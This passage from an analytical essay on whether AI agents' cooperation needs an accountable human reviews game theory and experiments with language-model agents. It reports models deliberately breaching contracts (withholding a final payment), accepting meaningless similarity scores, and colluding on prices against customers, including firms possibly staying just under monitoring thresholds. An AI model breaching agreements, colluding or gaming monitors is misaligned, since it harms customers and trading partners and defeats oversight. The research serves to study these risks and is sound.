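With three players, if each program simulates both of the others 90% of the time, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the total may never stop growing. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go. Simulation can then support almost all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues also proved that it can't support all of them without the shared sequence.

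Glass uses ordinary language instead of code. Players write their strategies as documents, and a language model reads both and decides whether one player shares a sum of money with the other. Rewording a strategy does no harm if the model interprets it correctly, but the model can misread a cooperative strategy and refuse to share. In a tournament of nine strategies, the top seven all called for reading the other player's document first, while "always share" came eighth and "always take" came last.

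Agents from different companies will usually know much less about each other than this. They may know only that they use models from the same family, or have only a few of each other's answers to test questions. Duclaux and colleagues built a version of the theory in which each program receives a belief about the other instead of the other's text. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, better information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and it also produced more cooperation when successful programs gradually replaced unsuccessful ones.

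### Delegated moves and binding contracts

A mediator achieves much the same result without revealing any agent's code. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, credits the idea to a 2009 article by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz. Each agent may delegate its move to the mediator, a third party that acts according to who else has delegated. In the timber game, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and if only one does, defect for that one. The table gives the buyer's payoffs, and the supplier's follow the same pattern.

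| | Supplier's agent delegates | Supplier's agent delivers | Supplier's agent sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Buyer's agent pays** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Buyer's agent cancels** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is at least as good for the buyer as either alternative in every column, and strictly better if the supplier delegates too. A selfish agent can therefore delegate without knowing anything about its partner, but it has to know that the mediator will follow the rule and controls both the payment and the delivery.

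Contracts let agents choose their own moves but change the payoffs. Suppose both agents agree that whoever cheats will pay the other 3, and that software will collect the money. If both cheat, the payments cancel out.

| | Supplier's agent delivers | Supplier's agent sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent pays** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Buyer's agent cancels** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other side does, as it would be with a fine of more than 2. The transfer is a kind of sanction, but the parties have agreed to it beforehand, nobody has to decide to impose it, and it compensates the victim. If both agents respond to the payoffs, the transfer never has to happen. But the cheat must have 3 that the software can take, so a contract between strangers may also need a bond.

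Hadfield and Koh cite 2022 work by Andreas Haupt and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning programs cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. Payments can also settle conflicts in which nobody is cheating. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One pays the other to give way, and the assistant that gives way can spend the money on a request that matters more to its user.

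People fill the gaps in their contracts with shared norms and the goodwill that comes from wanting to do business again. But software that transfers 3 when no timber arrives has no rule for timber that arrives wet, unless someone anticipated that.

### Expecting the other to choose alike

Two agents might also cooperate without any commitment, because they are alike. Barasz and colleagues trace this argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. If two equally rational players face the same problem, they should reach the same answer, just as two good students adding the same numbers get the same result. Either both will cooperate or both will cheat, and both do better if they cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality".

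The argument doesn't need perfect similarity. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will make the same choice as it does. Its expected payoffs are

- cooperating: 3*q*
- cheating: *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

Cooperating is at least as good when 3*q* ≥ 5 − 4*q*, or *q* ≥ 5/7, which is about 71%.

This calculation treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what the other will do, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. The buyer's choice doesn't affect the supplier's, so the buyer gets more by cancelling, whatever the supplier does. Philosophers have argued for decades about which theory is right, and the economist Ken Binmore rejected cooperation in the single-round dilemma as irrational.

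The argument is more plausible for copies of a program than for people. Two copies of a model with the same prompt and no randomness in their output will make the same choice, so *q* is 1. But agents that trade with each other have different owners, instructions and roles. If *q* falls to 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and cheating is worth 2.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues described a variant in 2023 that avoids the philosophical dispute. Each program receives a score for how similar the two programs are and uses it to choose a move. A designer who swaps a cooperative program for a cheating one lowers the score, and the other program can respond by defecting. The swap then causes the designer a loss, so a designer who follows causal decision theory has a reason to submit the cooperative program. The method depends on the score being accurate, and a designer who wanted to cheat would try to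 make the cheating program look similar.

### Somebody has to run it

A defender of the necessity claim can reasonably reply to most of this that somebody has to run the mediator, certify that the supplier is running the program it showed the buyer, and make sure that the software collects the transfer. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) counts arrangements as institutions if they change the payoffs or make conditional promises binding, and institutions have always depended on people. Perhaps the accountable human is now responsible for the infrastructure instead of the agent.

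The mediator's operator could be tempted to cheat, just as the supplier was. If the operator secretly made the buyer pay and sent no timber, the supplier would get 5 instead of 3, so the supplier could offer a bribe of up to 2. An operator that handles a thousand such sales could collect nearly 2,000. The operator will follow the rule only if it expects to lose at least that much by cheating, or if it is honest for some other reason. The judge in the law merchant model could also profit from dishonesty, and stayed honest partly to protect a business.

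The reply defends a weaker claim than the original. The operator answers for whether the mediator follows its rule, not for what either agent does. Neither agent's owner needs to be identifiable or have anything to lose. This matters in practice because licensing and inspecting one operator is much easier than tracing the owners of a thousand agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect that people often won't be able to oversee AI agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. The operator would therefore have to answer mostly for rules it had set in advance.

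Cryptography may reduce even this role. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to let agents make contracts with each other "without intermediaries". The supplier's agent could attach a mathematical proof that a particular program had produced its answer, and the buyer's agent could check the proof without trusting the supplier or anybody else. According to ARIA, such methods are not yet practical for many applications. Secure hardware, such as a chip that can confirm which program it is running, is already practical but gives weaker guarantees, and the buyer has to trust the chip's maker.

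Some purely digital trades could work without a trusted operator. Suppose one agent sells another the solution to a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. A program on a blockchain can release the payment if and only if the solution is correct, so neither side can cheat, even if they are strangers who will never meet again. The people whose computers maintain the blockchain may lose money if they falsify it, but they can be anonymous. They have a stake without being accountable, so this kind of trade is a counterexample even to the weaker claim that an accountable human must be responsible for the infrastructure.

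The timber sale is harder because a proof that the supplier's agent ran an honest program doesn't stop the supplier from telephoning the driver and cancelling the delivery. If the program is a large neural network, the buyer can also infer little about how it will behave next time from knowing exactly which one ran.

A computer also can't directly check whether the timber arrived. ARIA treats this as an unsolved research problem, and asks how an agent could verify that a sensor reading is authentic or that a factory really made something in the way it claims. A sealed scale at the furniture maker's gate could sign a statement that 20 tonnes had arrived, but it couldn't distinguish timber from bricks. Better sensors would settle more of these questions, but not whether the wood was "properly seasoned" if the contract required that and the two sides understood it differently.

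Such disputes need a judge, and ARIA's own plan includes dispute resolution among the things that languages for agents' contracts should cover. The judge doesn't have to be human, but whoever decides whether the wood was properly seasoned may be offered a bribe, like the mediator's operator. An arbitration firm has a reputation and a business to lose, which an AI evaluator may not have. A supplier that finds a way to fool an AI evaluator once can probably fool it in every sale.

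## What experiments with language-model agents show

In a real timber sale, somebody owns the yard, so it is hard to tell whether an agent's honesty depends on what the owner could lose. Researchers can remove that stake by having language models play similar games for points, so that no human gains or loses when one model cheats another. If the models still cooperate, that counts against the claim that cooperation among AI systems causally depends on an accountable human having something at stake.

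### With nothing added, models defect

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In a three-player public-goods game, a contribution of 1 paid 0.5 to each player, including the contributor. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense, so each had a reason to slightly undercut the other until both reached 2.

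The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned step by step before choosing. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each model to maximise its own points and didn't name the games, although Gemini recognised the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs in at least one case. Every combination of models played three times, and the study produced more than 50,000 decisions. The results were rescaled so that 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates.

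With nothing added to the games, the average score was 0.072. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public-goods game. The other models nearly always defected.

Earlier studies had linked defection to reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, observed that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models become free riders in public-goods games. In CoopEval, however, Gemini defected whether or not it reasoned first, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would spread defection to models that don't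 reason.

The finding also holds in newer models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The models were told to earn as many points as possible, and defecting always earns more in a single prisoner's dilemma, so a model that follows its instructions will defect. Their defection is therefore not evidence that they are unusually selfish. But the baseline does show that points in a prompt are enough to lead these models to defect, so any cooperation under other rules is not just a habit of cooperating.

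### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again and again. They read that there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, and they saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners at random after every round and saw the new partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version they also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done, and so on back.
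- **Mediation.** Each model proposed a rule for a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each then chose whether to delegate its move to the winner.
- **Contracts.** Each model proposed payments attached to each action. The models voted again, and the winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
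| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation that starts with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of those that earn more against the current population. Without a mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o and what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the models that use the mechanism badly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have benefited them. The simulation can't cover the reputation games because it needs a score for each pairing of models, and partners in those games keep changing.

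The selection results are weaker evidence against the causal reading than the plain averages, because the simulation represents users who switch to whichever model earns more, and those users have something at stake. A program could copy the higher-earning model instead, but the averages don't depend on copying at all.

An average also doesn't show who gained. Contracts move points between players, so a shrewd negotiator can end up with more points than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 and Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's score to its sometimes being "overly nice".

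All of these mechanisms should work in theory. The theorem applies to any game in which the players choose once, at the same time, and every player strictly prefers some other outcome to an equilibrium such as mutual defection. With mediation or contracts, the players can obtain the better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, even after somebody has deviated. Repetition gives the same result if another round is likely enough. So does the fuller version of reputation, provided players can see the whole history.

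The models received only three rounds of history. For short histories, and for the simpler version of reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium if the history is long enough and another round likely enough. That equilibrium may rest on threats that the players would not want to carry out. The experiment's settings meet both requirements in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that cheats gains 3 − 2 = 1 immediately. If its partners then defect for three rounds, it loses 1 in each, for a discounted loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952, which is more than it gained.

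Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't predict cooperation. To cooperate, a model has to identify the better equilibrium and predict that its partners will too. This was fairly easy with contracts, since one good proposal was often enough. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did.

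### Why records of past conduct helped so little

Repetition and reputation make cheating unprofitable by the same arithmetic, but reputation scored only about half as much. On the same scale, the simpler version of reputation scored about 0.67 in the trust game and 0.41 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.17 in the public-goods game and 0.04 in the traveller's dilemma.

In the two games where it failed, all the models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round, when nobody had a record yet. Later partners then saw those moves in the models' records.

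The models also gave each other little reason to earn a good record. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time, as deterrence requires. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. An agent can read the new payoffs directly from a contract, but it has to interpret a record of past moves. When models explained their choices in the reputation games, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended, far more than under any other mechanism. The language models also had no agreed rule for reading the records, unlike the traders in Kandori's model, so each had to work out whether a past defection was fraud or punishment for fraud.

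The theorem favours the fuller record because it contained the information needed to tell them apart, but the models scored lower with it. This difference is not very robust, since the models scored higher with the fuller record in two of five settings when Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the history and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the same tests, average payoffs with the simpler record fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, on a scale where 1 is universal defection and 2 is universal cooperation. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a good record should become more valuable when another round is more likely. It suggests that the models were probably not weighing a present gain against future losses.

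These results come from only two designs. A system that summarised each agent's conduct under an agreed standard, as a marketplace rating tries to do, might work much better. Tewolde makes the same point about mediation and contracts, whose success may be partly due to the voting.

### Cooperating with a partner that seems similar

Kundu and colleagues tested the argument that an agent should cooperate with a partner likely to make the same choice. They told each model that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. At each level, they asked the model ten times for its move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

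Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

The models' explanations fit these thresholds fairly well. Many models treated the score as the probability *q* that the other player would make the same move, and most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 50%. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, as in the timber calculation, which raises the threshold to 75%.

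These selfish players cooperated in a single round without sanctions or a human with something at stake, but their cooperation depended on a score that may be meaningless. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from a set of moral dilemmas, an expert-level exam, or sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%. In the main test, three models also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

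Kundu and colleagues then measured how similar the five models actually were by comparing their answers to questions from four benchmarks, and gave the players the resulting scores. On the expert-level exam, the models' answers differed so much that nearly all the players defected, and the average payoff was 1.02. The researchers also had each model judge its similarity to another by reading that model's answers and reasoning. These ratings were much higher and less accurate. They led the same players to cooperate more, which raised the average payoff on that exam to 1.62.

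Kundu and colleagues make what they call a rough comparison between similarity and CoopEval's mechanisms. When the researchers measured similarity by comparing the models' answers to moral dilemmas or a personality test, the models scored about 0.72 on CoopEval's scale, which would rank similarity second, just above mediation. When the models judged similarity themselves from each other's explanations on the personality test, they scored 0.80, level with contracts. These rankings seem too high, because the similarity scores come from the prisoner's dilemma alone, while CoopEval's are averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts scored 0.84, mediation 0.83 and repetition 0.77. Similarity would then rank below all three when the researchers compared the answers, and at best between mediation and repetition when the models judged it themselves.

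A supplier could try to deceive the furniture maker by claiming a similarity of 90%. The models that accepted a score based on coin tosses would probably accept this claim too.

### Promises with and without enforcement

In CoopEval, software transferred the points, so contracts were always enforced. Real agents also make promises that nothing enforces, and somebody has to interpret the wording of those promises.

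Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied both in a board game called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a board of 16 red, blue and green squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour, and one player has no blue chips while the other has no red ones. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5. Players can promise to spend chips on each other's moves, but they may later break these promises, by choice or because they have run out of chips.

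Six models played on 80 boards, mostly once on each. Without contracts, they earned 77% of the best possible joint score, and both players reached the goal in 60% of games. They did not make 32% of the payments they had promised, but the rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into structured data, and software transferred each chip automatically. A player that couldn't hand over the chips it owed scored 0. This version raised the joint score to 89%. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

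On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the form of the contract made a large difference:

| Contract | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Structured data, automatic transfer | 79% |
| Ordinary language, judge model | 46% |

Structured and ordinary-language contracts both covered about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, so the players still had to make further deals. They made 1.4 further deals per game with structured contracts, but only 0.7 with ordinary-language ones. Models often refused a deal, saying that their contract already covered them, even though it didn't. An enforceable agreement can therefore do harm if the parties overestimate what it covers.

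Contracts also did less for cooperation on boards where one player could reach the goal alone. Automatic transfers raised the weaker player's reward by 68% on those boards but did not significantly raise the stronger player's, so the result falls short of cooperation if cooperation means that all parties do better.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed all enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Their test, ContractSim, resembles the monthly timber trade. A customer and a caterer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in ordinary language, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks while ingredient prices change and food spoils. They tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

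The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts could be expected to leave one side worse off than no deal. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. None of the contracts included terms for deliveries that fell short, although such terms could have improved them.

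To study performance separately, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves and ran 4,860 games in which each model dealt with a programmed partner. One of these partners kept to the contract until it saw a breach, then stopped dealing. Even against this partner, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90%, when it played the customer. It typically received all the food and then withheld the last payment, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. In the theory of repeated games, a known last round creates this weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol earned an average of 366 this way, compared with 344 for a programmed customer that kept to the contract.

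The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so impossible terms do not fully explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'.

The breach rate fell to between 3% and 13% when a few words added to the prompt either forbade a model to break the contract first or described repeated dealings in which a breach would have negative consequences later. The models lost much of their extra profit as a result, and suppliers that received both additions earned considerably less than the programmed supplier that kept to the contract.

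This is probably the best evidence in these studies for the necessity claim. As in the die-rolling experiments, the agent's honesty depends on its instructions, and an owner who fears no consequences has a reason to leave out the extra sentence because the breaches are profitable. But the experiment doesn't show that only an owner who fears a lawsuit would include it, and the researchers who wrote it had no money in the catering business.

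### What the results prove

A sound counterexample to the causal reading needs agents that can gain by cheating, no human who would bear the consequences, and cooperation that lasts. CoopEval's repeated games meet all three conditions. The same models that defected in single rounds scored 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma over 15 rounds, and no person lost money when one of them cheated. Repetition also needs less outside help than the other mechanisms, because it requires only a lasting partner and an accurate memory. The causal reading is therefore false as a claim about all AI agents, in practice as well as in theory.

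On the causal reading, a stake matters only if it changes behaviour, and the points clearly did, even though they are not money. The difference between points and money is a better reason to doubt that the scores would carry over to real trade than to accept the claim. Models in the payoff-scaling experiments behaved differently when every penalty grew by the same factor, so an agent with 100,000 in a bank account may not act like one playing for 3 points.

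The researchers also gave the agents institutions that worked perfectly and were free to use. The software recorded every move correctly, followed the mediator's rule, collected every payment due under a contract and couldn't be bribed. The experiments therefore can't show whether cooperation would survive if the mediator's operator could gain by cheating, or whether that operator would need to be an accountable human.

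In the reputation games, each player also had a permanent number, so an agent with a ruined record couldn't return under a new name. Even so, reputation was the least effective mechanism. The games therefore don't rule out the narrower claim that agents in markets of strangers need an accountable human. The contract results come closer to refuting it, since contracts worked between players who met only once and had no records. But they worked only because a cheat couldn't leave before paying.

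A defender of the view that cooperation requires an accountable human could add that language models learn from text by people who live with courts and reputations, so their cooperation may derive from human accountability. The models' explanations are mixed evidence for this. Under every mechanism in CoopEval, the models most often cited their own payoff and strategic equilibrium, but in the repetition and reputation games they also frequently mentioned trust or influence over other players. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, so the objection remains open. Even if it is right about where the cooperation came from, it does not follow that each agent now needs an accountable human.

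None of these studies varied whether an accountable human stood behind an agent while holding everything else fixed. Sajja and colleagues came closest, but they changed what the agent read about consequences, not what anyone stood to lose. A direct test might give the same agent to two groups of owners and fine only one group for the agent's breaches. In each group, only half the owners would be allowed to rewrite the agent's instructions. If fines reduced breaches only where owners could do so, the human stake would be working through those rewrites. A further group of agents could be told falsely that their owners were liable. If they behaved as well as the agents whose owners were fined, the statement would be enough to produce the effect without a human stake.

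## When AI agents cooperate at other people's expense

In CoopEval, cooperation raised the players' scores and couldn't harm anyone outside the games, but cooperation in a market can. On the protective reading, outsiders can't rely on AI agents' cooperation to serve them unless an accountable human has a stake in it. Most of the evidence on this comes from pricing.

### Two sellers and their customers

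Suppose two timber yards sell similar wood, which costs them 10 a load, and each lets an AI agent set its price every week. A yard that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 40 − 2*p* + *r* loads. Its profit is (*p* − 10)(40 − 2*p* + *r*), which is highest when *p* = (60 + *r*)/4. If both yards follow this rule, they end up charging 20, which is the competitive price. A single owner of both yards would charge 25. The table gives the first yard's weekly profit, then the second's.

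| | Second yard charges 25 | Second yard charges 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **First yard charges 25** | 225, 225 | 150, 250 |
| **First yard charges 20** | 250, 150 | 200, 200 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means charging 25. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show that the payoffs have this order across a family of such markets. Suppose each yard responds to a price cut by charging 20 from then on. The high price then lasts if δ is at least (250 − 225)/(250 − 200) = 0.5, the same threshold as in the monthly timber trade.

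The customers buy 40 loads a week at 20 but only 30 at 25. They pay 5 more per load, or 150 in total, and go without 10 loads that were worth about 25 more to them than those loads would have cost at the competitive price of 20. The yards gain 50 between them, and their customers lose about 175.

Tools that help honest traders would also help these yards fix prices. If a contract makes a yard pay its rival 60 for cutting its price, each yard does better by charging 25, whatever the rival does. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, but software that collects payments automatically will enforce this one unless someone has programmed it not to.

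### How programs learn to keep prices high

The yards' agents may not need a contract. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Such a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in the long run, given the prices that both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often as time passes. After each round it moves the estimate for the price it chose towards

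this round's profit + δ × (the best estimate for the new situation)

This rule doesn't include the rival's interests or any agreement. But suppose both programs are charging 25 and the first happens to try 20, earning 250 instead of 225. If the second program's table favours a low price after a cut, the first then earns less for several rounds, so its estimate for cutting the price falls. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices.

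High prices can also result from poor learning. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that some algorithms explore too little and abandon competitive strategies too soon. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found retaliation in one market and poor learning in another. They copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to deviate for a single round, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. Q-learning sellers answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the deviation lost money. Q-learning traders in a simulated asset market also came close to cartel behaviour, but their rivals never reacted to a deviation, and deviating was profitable. These traders had stopped placing aggressive orders because bad luck had made those orders look unprofitable.

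Many other algorithms end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. One algorithm, called UCB, kept prices near the ceiling when paired with itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 reached roughly competitive prices, although pairs that didn't learn from their rivals' prices typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to get there. A timber yard that changes its price weekly can't wait that long for its software to learn, which is one reason people doubted that such results mattered in practice.

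### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without first being trained in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for 300 rounds. Each model saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers told each model to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The models could communicate only through their prices.

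GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price under both versions of the instructions that the researchers tried. The first version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and it led to profits close to a monopolist's. The second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices than the first. In a repeat of the experiment in February 2026, GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79 under the first version, which is 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. A monopolist would have charged 1.92.

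Keppo and colleagues tested how well such high prices persist when the sellers differ. Most of their sellers used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They made some sellers patient, by asking them to maximise profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
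| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient large model, one patient smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

A market with five sellers therefore protected its customers quite well, even though no one was accountable to them. But three sellers protected customers less well than two, and using models of different sizes hardly helped, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

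The short-sighted sellers' low prices seem to conflict with another result from Fish and colleagues. When they told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, its average price hardly changed. The wording probably explains the difference, since their instructions still asked the model to maximise profit over many periods.

Bichler and colleagues found that the way a company connects a model to its market can affect prices as much as the model's instructions do. Models that saw the full price history and set one price per round kept prices high, even when the cheaper seller got all the customers. Models that saw only a summary of their results, and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. An inspector who knew the model and had read its instructions could therefore misjudge the likely price.

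It is less clear that the language models were colluding. Economists usually reserve the word for cases where sellers keep prices high by punishing any seller that cuts its price. Fish and colleagues observed that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which looks like reward and punishment. But Tran and Yu point out that a seller maximising only its current profit would also follow its rival part of the way down. When they forced price cuts on nine untrained language-model sellers, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished the cuts. Some of the others seemed to fix on particular numbers. For example, Qwen3-8B charged far more than the monopoly price, but almost exactly the monopoly price when the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten.

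Fish and colleagues have better evidence that the models expected punishment. When they reset some games to an earlier round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model raised its price slightly. The two findings are compatible, because a seller can keep its price up to avoid a price war that its rival would never start. Customers pay the same price whether or not the rival would start one.

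All of these markets were simulations. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data on companies using language models to set prices, because the practice is so new. There is some evidence on older pricing software. For example, a study they cite of German petrol stations found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted such software.

### A ban compared with penalties

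If sellers' agents can collude unprompted, an obvious remedy is to tell them not to. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with rules that carried penalties, using a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had already found that language models in such a market divide it by concentrating on different products, so that each comes close to having a monopoly.

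The researchers ran 90 games under each of three arrangements, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. The first arrangement had no rules. The second added a ban on collusion and market division to each model's instructions. In the third, a program compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds. It warned firms that seemed to be dividing the market, then fined them 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend them. Firms could earn back good standing, and both firms could see the rules and their current status.

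| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score (0 to 4)** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Games with strong or severe collusion** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Games with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Rules with penalties reduced the score in all six pairings, but the ban made no reliable difference. When GPT-5 Mini played itself, the average score rose from 2.93 without rules to 3.60 with the ban.

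Instructions sometimes work better than this. A few added words greatly reduced breaches of contract in the catering experiment, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid colluding on price. A model can easily tell whether it has withheld a payment, but it may find market division much harder to recognise, since concentrating on one product can look like ordinary good business.

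The penalties may have worked somewhat less well than the results suggest. The collusion score measures specialisation and market concentration, and the program that imposed the fines monitored both. A firm that learned to stay below the thresholds would score well even if its customers gained little. Profits also fell, which suggests that the firms did compete more, but the fines themselves caused some of that fall. The firms under the third arrangement also received regular guidance on how to return to good standing, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the guidance.

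Even so, this is evidence against the protective reading. The fines came out of the agents' simulated profits, so no owner lost anything, and the researchers who designed the rules had no stake in the market. The result doesn't fully refute that reading, because about a quarter of the games still ended in strong or severe collusion, and the researchers didn't test whether agents with accountable owners would have done better or worse. Enforcement was also easier than it is for a real competition authority, since the program had access to everything both firms produced and nobody could bribe it.

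### To whom the owner answers

Suppose each timber yard now has an identifiable owner with a lot of money in the business. If a yard's agent cuts the price to 20, the rival suffers and retaliates, and the owner loses 25 in every later week, so the owner has a stake in how the agent treats the rival. But when the agent overcharges customers, the owner gains 25 a week. Having more money at stake would only strengthen the owner's reason to keep the price at 25.

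Making the owner accountable doesn't help if the owner answers to the wrong people. Suppose the yard belongs to a company whose manager has to explain the week's profit to the board and may lose a bonus if it falls. The manager is fully accountable, but only for profit, and so has a reason to choose the higher price. For accountability to protect customers, the manager would have to answer to them, or to a court or public authority acting on their behalf.

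An owner in this position can get collusion without asking for it. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process repeatedly revised the sellers' instructions. The revised instructions made high prices more stable, even in markets that the process had not used. A yard that keeps whichever instructions earn the most could end up with similar ones without anyone deciding to collude.

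The company that supplies the agents may have its own reasons to want high prices. Hadfield and Koh suggest that it could sell agents that are good at sustaining them with each other. The agents would work well for each yard, and the supplier would never deal with the customers who paid those prices.

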